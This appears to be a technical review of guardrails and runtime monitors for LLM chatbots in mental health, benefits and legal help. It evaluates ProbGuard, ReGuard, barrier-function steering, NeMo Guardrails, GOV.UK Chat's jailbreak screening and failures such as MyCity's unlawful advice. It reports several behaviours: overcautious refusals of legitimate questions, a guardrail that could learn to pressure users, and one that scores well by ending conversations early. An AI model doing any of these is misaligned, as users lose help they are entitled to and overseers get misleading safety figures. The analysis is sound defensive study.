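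Designers can often replace such a duty with a rule that a monitor can enforce. They can set a deadline, such as requiring the system to offer a resource within two replies of the disclosure, or they can attach the duty to an action that the service controls, as the rule about closing a conversation does. Both versions are weaker than "eventually" in one sense, since the user may leave before the deadline or before the system tries to close the conversation.

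Agent-C's rules about what must come after a call have the same limit. Agent-C can detect when the model tries to end a session before completing a required step, but the session may still end in an error state without that step. In a benefits office, for example, an agent might suspend a payment and never send the letter that explains why. A developer would need to send every such case to a person who can finish the work.

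*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before it runs. The agent first writes its whole plan as a restricted program. CaMeLoT then searches every path through that program for one that breaks a rule, such as by opening an incident ticket and never closing it. If it finds one, it describes the path to the model, which can repair the plan. The method treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

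Checking that an agent's plan contains a required step works for office procedures whose steps are known in advance, such as processing a standard claim. Even then, the step can fail when the agent carries it out. A counselling conversation has no such plan, because each reply depends on what the user writes next.

### Rates and running totals

Kekatos and colleagues also note that past-time logic with only true and false values can't express rates. For example, a service might want no more than one reply in five to contain advice that the user didn't ask for. To check this over a whole conversation, a monitor has to count both the total replies and the replies containing such advice, and a fixed number of bits can't hold counts that may grow without limit.

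A rule about a short, fixed window can be written, but it is clumsy. To limit the tutor to three critical remarks in any five replies, a designer could write five separate rules, each forbidding a different set of four of the last five replies from all being critical. For a window of fifty replies, the list of rules would be unmanageable.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* names stream monitors such as RTLola and TeSSLa as a complement for duties that involve numbers. A stream monitor calculates as events arrive, so it can keep a running count or average. The code is easy to write, but a more expressive logic doesn't determine what a service's limit should be.

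### How far the tests are from health and benefits work

None of these experiments involved patients, benefit claimants or people seeking legal help. Dantas and colleagues' review excluded chatbots that only hold conversations. It gave the lowest certainty grade to seven of the nine main claims it assessed, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow field.

The retail tests are the closest to public services. Checking someone's identity before opening a record, or paying money only to an approved account, is much the same task in a shop and in a benefits office. A monitor that enforces these rules in a shop could probably be used in a benefits office without major changes, if the office's databases are accurate and developers write the functions that query them.

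Events are much harder to label in mental health than in cooking games. "The agent took the knife" is easy to label, and even then the weakest labeller was wrong 13% of the time in that game. Clinicians disagree about whether someone has disclosed suicidal intent. A temporal monitor would still be useful there because it tracks the order of events exactly, but the crisis detector's errors would carry over into its verdicts.

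Writing the rules is also harder in these fields. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate ordinary English into Agent-C's rules. But on a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of descriptions into a formal planning language. Describing a whole task in a planning language is more demanding than stating a before-or-after rule, so both findings may be right.

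Rules also need exceptions, and a missing one can cause serious harm. If a shop insists that refunds go to the original payment method, the worst result is usually an annoyed customer. A benefits office following the same rule exactly would keep paying a woman's money into an account her abusive partner controls until somebody wrote an exception.

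## Filters that predict trouble or steer the model

Alamdari and colleagues predict breaches by having the agent's model generate several possible continuations at every step, which takes extra model calls. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses less computation because it forecasts from records of past runs. It estimates how likely the system is to break a rule, given its current state, and intervenes if the risk is too high. Other researchers have trained guardrails to recover from dangerous states, or to adjust a reply while the model is still writing it.

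### Predicting a breach from past runs

ProbGuard reduces each moment of a run to a symbolic state, a short list of true-or-false facts that experts choose. For a household robot, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. ProbGuard then counts how often each state follows each other state in the recorded runs, which gives a table of probabilities called a Markov chain.

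Suppose a support service sorts the moments of its conversations into three states, with these invented probabilities:

| Current state | Next state calm | Next state strained | Next state breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Strained | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

From the strained state, the chance of a breach on the next step is 0.2. Within two steps it is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, because the conversation can breach at once or stay strained and then breach. Within three steps it is

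0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.356

The term 0.3 × 0.02 is the probability that the conversation calms down, becomes strained again and then breaches. The chance of a breach within three steps from the calm state is only 0.048.

ProbGuard's threshold, θ, is the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe. If θ is 0.9 and the forecast covers three steps, the service intervenes in strained conversations, where that probability is 0.644, but not in calm ones, where it is 0.952. If θ is 0.6, it intervenes in neither.

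The length of the forecast matters as much as the threshold. Over 20 steps, the chance of a breach is 48% even from the calm state, so with θ at 0.9 the service would intervene in every conversation from the start. With no time limit, a breach is certain from both states. ProbGuard's basic calculation has no limit, which suits household tasks because they end. A support service would need to set one or add a state for conversations that have ended safely.

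#### How far to trust the estimate

The probabilities are imprecise when there are few records. If 4 of 20 visits to the strained state led directly to a breach, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Breaches that never occurred in the records are a bigger problem, because simple counting gives them a probability of zero. ProbGuard can avoid this by adding one imaginary occurrence of every possible move. After 20 visits to the strained state without a breach, the estimate would be 1 in 23.

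With enough recorded runs, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues can guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. They calculate that this takes 185 to 1,016 runs in their driving tests and 530 to about 100,000 in their household tests. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover their own results, because their experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task.

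More runs wouldn't fix a badly chosen set of states. A Markov chain forecasts from the current state alone, so a conversation that has just become strained gets the same forecast as one that has been strained for ten turns. In the TherapyProbe transcripts, the warning sign was the long series of validating replies. A designer could include the length of that series in the state, but each true-or-false fact added can double the number of states. Ten such facts give up to 1,024 states, which leaves fewer examples of each.

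The chain also describes one model with one group of users. If the provider updates the model, the service needs new records, whereas a rule about confirming someone's identity applies to any model.

#### Results in driving and housework

For the driving tests, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't contain a language model. In seven simulated scenarios, ProbGuard raised an alarm before every violation. The researchers then ran it on safe drives to count false alarms.

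| Threshold θ | Average warning, shortest and longest of the seven scenarios | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports the 38.66-second warning, but at that threshold ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive, so the result doesn't show that it can tell unsafe drives from safe ones. At the threshold without false alarms, ProbGuard warned less than a second before the violation in three of the seven scenarios.

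Wang, Poskitt and colleagues conclude that ProbGuard predicts violations earlier than REDriver, an older system. But REDriver's strictest setting warned earlier than ProbGuard's 0.3 threshold in three scenarios and later in two. The researchers don't report REDriver's false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show which system is better.

The household tests used a language-model agent, GPT-4o-mini, in a simulated home. When ProbGuard predicted trouble, it either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning included the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction.

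| Response to a predicted breach | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs but left about 90% of tasks unfinished. In a support service, that would mean ending most conversations early. The warning had a much better trade-off. With it, the agent had about half as many unsafe runs as with stopping at θ = 0.3 and completed almost as many tasks, although nothing forced it to follow the warning.

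ProbGuard's forecast is fast because it can calculate the risk for every state in advance and look it up. This took less than 50 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. A service would also need time to extract the facts that define the state, which usually requires another model call in a conversation.

### Learning how to recover

ProbGuard lets the developer choose the response. Pandya and colleagues train the alarm and the response together in a guardrail called ReGuard. They define failure by real-world outcomes, such as a crash or an overspent budget, rather than by labeling text as safe or unsafe. A margin function, ℓ, measures how far the current state is from failure and is negative once failure has happened.

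They then define the value of a situation z, where z is the agent's record of the interaction so far:

V(z) = max over π of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s(t)) ]

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. The minimum is the closest the system comes to failure under a given policy, and the maximum is that value for the policy that stays farthest from failure. If V(z) is negative, no policy can prevent failure, as with the car two feet from the wall.

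In their shopping simulation, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. Suppose the budget is $50 and the cart holds items costing $40, $30, $25 and $10. The agent can remove two items, and only the total at checkout counts. It can get the total down to $35 by removing the $40 and $30 items, so the value starts at 15. If it removes the $10 item first, the best it can do next is remove the $40 item, which leaves $55, so the value drops to −5. A check on that first removal alone would probably approve it, because it lowers the total.

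To use this as a filter, ReGuard estimates Q(z, a), the value if the agent takes action a and then recovers as well as it can. ReGuard allows the action if Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q, so it uses the same calculation to detect trouble and choose the fallback.

#### How the training works

ReGuard learns Q by trial and error in a simulator. After each action, the simulator returns the new margin, and training moves the estimate of Q(z, a) towards

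(1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here s′ and z′ are the new state and record, a′ is the next action, and γ is 0.99. The formula takes the smaller of the current margin and the best value available later, because one bad moment is enough for failure. Keeping γ slightly below 1 helps the estimates converge.

The guardrail, a small one-billion-parameter Llama model, reads a text description of the situation and treats each token it could write as an action. Training for the driving task took 400,000 iterations and 66 hours on one graphics card. A language model trained only to avoid failure can start producing gibberish, so to write advice in full sentences, ReGuard blends its safety estimates with the original model's preferences.

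Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, because the trained model only approximates the true value function.

#### Results of the three simulations

ReGuard had a failure rate of 18.8% in the driving task, compared with 59.4% for GPT-5, which received the same text descriptions without special training. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models may do better. However, ReGuard overestimated what its fallback could prevent, detecting only 56% of the actions that would lead to a failure despite the fallback.

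A guardrail that ended the simulation at the first sign of danger had the lowest failure rate when protecting another driver. A moving car can't do this, and no more cars reached the goal than with no guardrail. A support service could also make its failure rate look good by ending difficult conversations.

In the shopping simulation, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget. GPT-4o did equally well with only a prompt, while three small Llama models each kept four or five within budget. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems, but the tie suggests that a capable model may not need this training for familiar tasks.

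Driver assistance is the closest of the three to a support conversation, because the guardrail's advice works only if someone else acts on it. In one version, ReGuard gave advice only when the simulated driver was about to make a dangerous move. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with one that followed only urgent-sounding advice. ReGuard still intervened on 62% and 72% of steps, respectively.

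The guardrail was given the correct move, as in the version where it advised at every step, but no one can supply the correct move in therapy. In the every-step version, safety training lowered the failure rate with the ordinary driver by only 1.5 percentage points, from the untrained model's 16.6%. With the urgent-only driver, it lowered the rate by about 10 points, from 56.7%.

In one example, ReGuard persuaded the reluctant driver by stressing the danger and putting its suggestion in capital letters. Such urgency is sensible near an obstacle, but this training rewards any wording that produces the right outcome. A mental health version could therefore learn to frighten or pressure people, so its developers would need separate rules about how it may persuade.

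### Steering the reply as the model writes it

ReGuard replaces an action that another model has already proposed. A filter can also intervene earlier, between one token and the next. A language model calculates hidden states for every token. These are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Researchers have applied the barrier condition from control theory to both the choice of tokens and the hidden states.

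#### Removing tokens

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies a safety filter to the tokens that Llama 3 proposes. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, scores the text. For example, if the score is 0.40 above the acceptable minimum and each token may use up at most 30% of that margin, the filter removes any token that would leave a margin below 0.28. Miyaoka and Inoue report that their method reduced the number of interventions needed.

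Their later paper, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), emphasises that the filter works without retraining the main model and can use an existing classifier. In *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka use the method to keep a model on topic, with specialised consultation systems and educational chatbots in mind.

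Unfinished text is difficult to score because a sentence that begins "You could skip" might end with "this section of the form" or with "lunch". A strict filter may remove a harmless word, while a lenient one may react only when few good endings remain. *RBCBF* combines barrier control with rollback, which returns to an earlier point in the draft and continues from there. It treats a violation at the end of a text as the result of risk that built up during generation. Rollback can prevent harm only if the user hasn't yet seen the text it removes.

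#### Adjusting hidden states

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe BarrierSteer in *Barrier Steering*. The method changes the model's hidden states but lets the model choose each token. They run the model on replies labelled safe or unsafe and save the hidden state at every token. Each token gets the label of the whole reply, so the polite opening of a harmful answer is labelled unsafe. They then train a small neural network, b, to give safe states positive scores and unsafe states negative scores.

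A developer can train a separate network for each kind of risk and combine them:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ b_k(h))

In this formula, h is the hidden state, b_k is the network for risk k, and κ is a large number. B is a smooth approximation of the lowest network score and never exceeds it. A positive B therefore means that every network classifies the state as safe, so high scores for some risks can't offset an unsafe score for another.

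If the state breaks the barrier condition, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change that satisfies it. A setting, α, controls how strongly it corrects. At the default of 0.01, the condition only requires the gap between an unsafe state and the safe region to shrink by 1% per token, which halves it after about 69 tokens, or several sentences. The measured results are much better than this minimum.

Tran and colleagues trained one network for each of 14 categories of risk and tested them on new prompts with Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from 2024. An automatic classifier judged the replies. The share of harmful replies fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single network, and to 0.9% with all 14 combined.

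The main experiments use exam questions, school mathematics problems and harmless prompts that sound risky. These tests don't measure fluency directly, so they could miss replies that are correct but stilted or cold.

| Qwen2-1.5B | No steering | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 55.7% | 55.7% | 50.2% | 37.8% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 24.9% | 13.0% | 12.4% | 7.3% |
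| Harmless prompts refused | 27.6% | 29.4% | 60.1% | 76.9% |

The mathematics score fell by almost half at the default setting. It fell just as far when α was ten times smaller, and three other steering methods had a similar effect on this model, so the set-up may be part of the cause. The three other models in the study lost less than two percentage points. The rise in refusals is a clearer warning for a support service, whose users often write harmless messages that sound alarming.

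BarrierSteer adds 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrects, or about half a second if it corrects every token in a 200-token reply. An earlier method that learns similar boundaries took 191 milliseconds per token, or about 38 seconds for the same reply.

The main practical restriction is that a service needs to read and change the model's hidden states, which it can do with an open-weight model but usually not with a commercial one. Tran and colleagues tested only models with up to nine billion parameters and left the most capable models to future work.

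#### Keeping a distance from the limit

In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025), Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada treat the model's tokens as a system that moves continuously, and control only the first token to influence the last one. According to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), they prove that this works for almost any choice of the model's weights under mild assumptions.

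The method keeps a toxicity score below a threshold but lets it come as close as it likes. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, extend it with a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit near a chosen margin. One version is

V(h) = ln( h / (h − ε) )

where h is now the distance between the score and the threshold, and ε is the margin. With ε at 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 when h is 0.3, 2.4 when h is 0.11, and 4.6 when h is 0.101. The filter uses this penalty to set how quickly the score must move away from the threshold.

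Singh and colleagues prove that h never falls below its starting value or a chosen target, whichever is lower. If the target is 0.3, a run that starts at 0.2 stays at 0.2 or above. The proof requires a smooth classifier, a first token that always has some influence, corrections of unlimited size, and a run that doesn't start out moving too quickly towards the limit.

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a model with two tokens, each a point on a circle. The model produces no words, so the test can't measure fluency, and they make no claim about speed in real language models. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier method. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% broke the margin. They suspect this happened because the program updates its corrections in steps, while the proof assumes continuous updates.

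The larger margin took 56 times as much control effort. In a real model, corrections of that size might damage the text. When the researchers added disturbances, the new filter crossed the threshold in 18% of runs at a moderate level and 65% at twice that level. The earlier method crossed it in 55% and 78%.

### What the guarantees are about

| Method | What the mathematics guarantees | What the guarantee needs |
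|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | The estimated risk is close to the true risk | Enough recorded runs, and states that include everything relevant |
| ReGuard | Nothing formal | |
| CBF-LLM | The classifier's score for the text stays acceptable | An acceptable token at every step |
| BarrierSteer | The hidden state stays in the learned safe region or moves back towards it | Smooth behaviour that a simple approximation can predict from one token to the next |
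| Barrier-Lyapunov filter | The toxicity score stays a set distance below the threshold | A simplified model, a smooth classifier and unlimited corrections |

None of these guarantees the user's safety. The draft "You could start with 300", in reply to a question about cutting calories, contains nothing toxic. Miyaoka and Inoue's later system aims for positive replies, and Tessa's reply was positive when it congratulated a woman who had typed "Don't eat". A filter could keep both replies inside its safe region throughout and so satisfy its proof.

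Tran and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their guarantees depend on the networks capturing the intended property and apply to hidden states, not to the text itself. A service could train the networks on replies its own clinicians have labelled. The filter would then enforce a more relevant property, but it would also reproduce the clinicians' mistakes and disagreements.

Steering is also harder to inspect than rules applied to extracted facts. Lyu and colleagues could trace their filter's extra blocks to one badly extracted fact because the filter had stored its facts. BarrierSteer's networks provide only scores, and the user receives a new reply that nobody has approved. Steering may suit general tone and obviously harmful content, but when a user discloses suicidal intent, a message that clinicians wrote in advance seems safer.

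### Outcome signals for therapy and legal help

A guardrail like ReGuard needs a measure of how close each state is to failure. The driving simulator provides one at every step. Pandya and colleagues describe getting reliable outcome signals as an open challenge in many fields, and it is especially hard in therapy.

A weekly symptom questionnaire measures an outcome that matters, but it gives one score for what may be hundreds of messages. The training algorithm would have to identify which messages helped, when most of the change may come from the person's job, family or medication. How often people return is much easier to record, but using it as the training signal would reward a chatbot for making them dependent. Suicide attempts are too rare and too terrible to learn from by trial and error. A simulated car can crash thousands of times during training, but no service can allow comparable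 harm to patients.

Training a guardrail on past records avoids new experiments, but the records can be misleading. People in the most danger receive the most crisis messages and also have the worst outcomes. Unless training corrects for this, the guardrail could treat crisis messages as a cause of harm.

A guardrail can be trained by trial and error on simulated patients, but it would learn whatever behavior the simulation rewards. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, that behavior would probably be constant validation.

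During a conversation, a service can record whether a user in apparent danger answered a direct question about suicide, or received a crisis number before leaving. These records measure the service's conduct rather than the user's recovery, but they are available quickly and clinicians can check them.

Some outcomes in legal help are much more like a distance from a wall. Suppose a claimant needs 10 days to collect the documents for an appeal. The margin could be the number of days she has to spare when she files. If the deadline is 12 days away, the margin is 2. If she follows a chatbot's suggestion to wait a week to see whether the office replies, the margin drops to −5, and she can no longer file on time even though the deadline is still five days away. The suggestion sounds reasonable, and a check on its wording would probably pass it.

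The outcome of the claim is a worse signal because the decision may take months, and someone with a weak case can lose after excellent advice. A guardrail trained on wins might also learn to discourage people with difficult cases from appealing.

None of the experiments with ProbGuard, ReGuard, BarrierSteer or the barrier-Lyapunov filter involved therapy or legal help. Deadlines and paperwork would be the easiest tasks to test first, because the rules are written down and a developer could build a simulator from them. The simulator would still need a realistic claimant who might misunderstand the advice, lose a letter or stop replying.

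## Keeping answers within an approved scope and approved sources

Public bodies that run legal and benefits chatbots tend to decide in advance which questions the chatbot may answer and which documents it may use. This control is simpler than a learned filter. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches approved documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them.

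A service built this way first classifies the question and refuses or redirects anything out of scope. It then retrieves approved text, drafts an answer and checks the draft. If the service can't answer safely, it hands the user over to a person.

### One question about a tenancy

Suppose a country has these rules. A landlord must give a tenant two months' written notice. A lodger, who shares the landlord's home, is entitled only to "reasonable" notice. A tenant who wants to contest a notice must apply to a tribunal within 14 days of receiving it.

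A woman asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord has to give her, and it answers two months, with a link to the page on tenants. In her next message she mentions that she shares a kitchen with the landlord. Then she asks, "So can I ignore the letter he gave me twelve days ago?"

The first answer is legal information because it states a rule. An answer to the last question would be legal advice because it would apply the rules to her case and recommend what to do. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* draws a similar line for the court system's chatbot, which may explain procedures and identify useful forms but may not tell people what to do in their case or predict what will happen.

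The chatbot's first answer correctly stated the rule for tenants, but the woman may be a lodger, and nothing in her first message showed this. A classifier that reads only her last message would probably label it a request for advice and refuse. If she is a tenant, she has two days left to apply. That deadline is what she most needs to know, and a refusal would leave it out.

A better reply would explain that tenants and lodgers have different rights, state the 14-day limit, and give the number of a housing adviser who can tell her which rules apply. Although that reply would contain only information, the service would still be making a small judgement about her case by using what she said about the letter and the kitchen to choose which rules to mention.

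Asking about her living arrangements at the start would have prevented the misleading answer. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* describes an analysis of conversation logs from a RAG system connected to UK government guidance, which found that a chatbot that answers immediately can misinterpret what the user needs. Clarifying questions help, but they also make the reply look more like advice. A Public Sector Network commentary points out that the more personalised an answer is, the more reasonable it is for someone to assume that the service has already interpreted the rules for them.

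Benefits questions raise the same problem, because eligibility usually depends on several facts about the claimant. America.gov, a US federal chatbot launched in September 2026, draws on more than 29,000 official sources. It answers questions about benefits and eligibility but can't file applications, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

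Remembering earlier messages can also cause mistakes. If the woman goes on to ask about her mother's flat, the shared kitchen no longer matters. The UK government's user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), advises people to clear their previous messages before starting a new topic because this makes answers more accurate. A guardrail that keeps facts across turns should therefore record who each fact is about.

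### Writing the scope as dialogue rules

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets developers write these limits in a small language called Colang. The developer names a kind of message, such as "asks for tenancy advice", and lists a few examples, such as "Should I move out?" The developer also writes the service's reply and a rule, called a flow, that connects that kind of message to the reply. When a message arrives, the toolkit finds the examples closest to it in meaning, and a language model uses them to decide what kind of message it is. The flow then determines the next step.

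The model may still mislabel a message that doesn't resemble the example, such as "He wants me gone by the first." If no flow applies, the toolkit can let the language model decide what to do next. A developer who wants a strict scope therefore needs a catch-all flow that redirects every message the other flows don't cover, which applies the fail-closed policy to topics.

The toolkit calls its rules "rails" and has separate types for different stages. Input rails check the user's message, dialog rails control the course of the conversation, and retrieval rails can remove or change passages before the model receives them. Execution rails cover tool use, and output rails check the draft. One output rail uses an LLM judge to check only whether the retrieved text supports the draft.

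### GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) has published much of the design of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK. GDS officially launched it in the GOV.UK app on May 14, 2026. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release on March 26. Benefits were among the three most popular topics.

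| Step | How GOV.UK Chat does it |
|---|---|
| Check the question | Code looks for personal data, and a model looks for attempts to manipulate the system |
| Classify the question | A model chooses a response strategy from a fixed set |
| Retrieve approved text | A search by meaning covers a filtered set of GOV.UK pages |
| Check the draft | A model tests it against numbered rules |
| Hand over to a person | Not available in the pilots |

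The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official transparency record from October 2025, describes the version GDS tested in the app. Code rejects any question that appears to contain a phone number, email address or card number. The rule is simple to enforce, but it would also reject a question from a claimant who pasted in an email address to ask whether it really belonged to the benefits office.

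For questions that pass, the model selects a type of response, such as a greeting, an explanation that it can't give advice, or a search for an answer. The search covered about 100,000 of the more than 700,000 pages on GOV.UK, after the Government Digital Service (GDS) excluded types of document that were likely to contain personal data or were unsuitable for a chatbot. The system splits each page at its headings and represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It also converts the question into a list of numbers and looks for the passages with the closest lists. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a further step gives more weight to current and relevant types of document.

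Splitting pages into passages can separate a rule from its exception. With about seven passages per page, a search could return the one that states a time limit but miss the one that lists who is exempt. GDS keeps each passage's headings with it, which helps the model interpret the passage but doesn't supply a missing exception.

#### Checking the draft

GDS added a check on the draft in 2024, after testers found problems that the team didn't think better prompts would solve. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of the decision, compares three designs. A separate model call for each rule would be easier to inspect but slower and more expensive. A model fine-tuned for the task would need a large set of examples. The team chose a single call that tests all the rules, although it recognised that such a complex prompt might fail. Lyu and colleagues' LLM judge, which also had to apply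 all its rules at once, missed crisis numbers that the same model could find when asked about them directly.

According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the checking model either passes the draft or returns the numbers of the rules the draft breaks, such as 3 and 4. Developers can see which rule blocked an answer, but they have to request an explanation separately. GDS keeps the rules in a private repository. Its published examples cover personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal, and the check also covers tone and quality. None of the published examples tests whether every statement in the draft follows from the retrieved pages. GDS calls this groundedness and measures it when evaluating the system.

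#### Results of the pilots

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the app with 641. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. The 90% figure is for all topics together, so accuracy on benefits questions could be higher or lower.

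GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the accuracy figure applies to the same questions, it answered about 79% of in-scope questions accurately and 9% inaccurately, and did not answer the other 12%.

Developers have to consider accuracy and the answer rate together, because a stricter check on drafts can raise accuracy while lowering the answer rate. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 drafts are accurate. If the check blocks half of the inaccurate drafts and 5% of the accurate ones, the service delivers 855 accurate answers and 50 inaccurate ones. The accuracy of delivered answers rises from 90% to 94.5%, but 45 people lose a correct answer. The 2024 decision record raises this concern about false alarms, and it gives the closed pilot as the reason for accepting that the check might miss some bad answers. Developers need to weigh both kinds of error again for a public service.

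The pilots also recorded 508 attempts to jailbreak the system, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS reports that its guardrails stopped all of them. This is good evidence that the guardrails can stop ordinary misuse. However, the count includes only attempts that somebody noticed, and GDS warns in its transparency record that no one can guarantee that every future attempt will fail.

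In the follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful, but GDS analysed only 45 responses, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 84%. Usefulness ratings are also a poor guide to accuracy, because people who know the rules well enough to spot a mistake would have less reason to ask. In the first test, in 2023, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the Government Digital Service (2024) acknowledged that the answers fell short of the accuracy GOV.UK requires.

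An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. Users liked a version that displayed each answer as the model wrote it. The current check needs the complete draft, so GDS says it would have to redesign some guardrails to offer this version.

#### An outside test

In Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*, a writer for the UK consumer organisation tried the public version on common tax questions. When she asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer or couldn't give advice. On the third attempt, it said that its response might have been unclear or misleading, or might have offered professional advice, and told her to rephrase the question. It still refused to answer after she rephrased it.

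That third message suggests that the system had written an answer and then blocked it. A service that refuses to recommend a plan for her estate, because that would be advice, could still give her information by listing the exemptions in published guidance. This would be more honest than inviting her to rephrase a question that the chatbot won't answer in any form.

The chatbot did better on rental income. It correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the October 5 deadline for new landlords to register. But it didn't explain that landlords must choose between the allowance and their actual expenses, or mention the digital reporting rules that began in April 2026 for landlords earning more than £50,000. When the writer asked directly about those rules, the chatbot explained them in detail, so it had access to the guidance but left it out of its first answer.

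A check that compares an answer with its sources wouldn't detect this kind of omission, because every statement in the answer was true. To detect it, the service would need a list of the points an answer must include for each common topic. Experts could write such lists for rental income or eviction notices, but could hardly do so for every topic on GOV.UK. GDS also avoids fixes aimed at particular questions because the chatbot covers so many subjects.

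This was one writer's informal test, so it can't give an error rate. Which? explains that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the correct tax and may have to pay a penalty. The tax authority is bound by its own incorrect advice only under narrow conditions, one of which is that the taxpayer reasonably relied on it. The app repeatedly tells users to check the answers, which makes reasonable reliance harder to argue.

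### A correct source, wrongly applied

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that some of its answers would lead businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot suggested landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 housing vouchers and told users that businesses could refuse cash, although the city had banned them from doing so in 2020.

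The answer about tips is the clearest example of a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct source. Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* quotes the chatbot correctly explaining that employees must report their tips to their employer, who must report them in turn. The chatbot then concluded that "therefore" an employer may take a portion of the tips, but the reporting rules don't determine who may keep the money.

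The answer about tips would have passed simple source checks because it cited a real rule and gave the right threshold of $20 a month. Ordinary code can guarantee that a chatbot displays only links to pages it retrieved, and it can check that every figure in the draft appears in those pages. To catch the error, a guardrail also has to check whether the retrieved text supports the claim that an employer may take a share of the tips.

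A stricter rule would stop the chatbot from calling an action legal unless an approved page explicitly permits it. If a page on payments doesn't mention a ban on refusing cash, the chatbot would reply that it can't confirm whether refusing cash is allowed. This rule would have stopped both the tips answer and the cash answer, as long as the guardrail recognised them as claims that an action is legal. It would also prevent the chatbot from confirming many lawful activities, because governments rarely publish pages covering everything people may do.

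Mayor Eric Adams admitted days after the first report that the answers were "wrong in some areas", but the city kept the chatbot online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Officials improved some of the answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. That warning conflicted with the chatbot's purpose, because business owners were using it to find out what the law required of them. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by February 4, 2026.

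### Outdated pages

An answer can match its source and still be wrong if the law has changed since the source was written. New York City's ban on cashless stores was about three years old when the MyCity chatbot launched, but no one can tell from the chatbot's wrong answer alone whether it used an old page, failed to retrieve the right one or never had a page on the ban.

GOV.UK Chat updates its search index whenever an editor publishes or changes a page, so the chatbot shouldn't keep using an old copy. The guidance itself must also be current, and the system must use the version that applies to the relevant date. A question about last year's tax return may require last year's threshold, even though the newest page gives a different one. A retrieval rule could compare the date in the question with the period each page covers, if editors recorded that period in a machine-readable form.

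Saved answers can become outdated too. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat keeps a user's conversation history for 90 days. A rule may change in that time, and although the link under a saved answer leads to the current page, the answer itself stays the same. A service could show the date of each answer and mark any whose source page has since changed.

### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska court system chose a much narrower scope. Its Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) covers only probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. AVA is meant to use only the court's own web pages, and it links to them with each answer. It doesn't review or file documents, and it directs people with other legal problems to the court's self-help pages.

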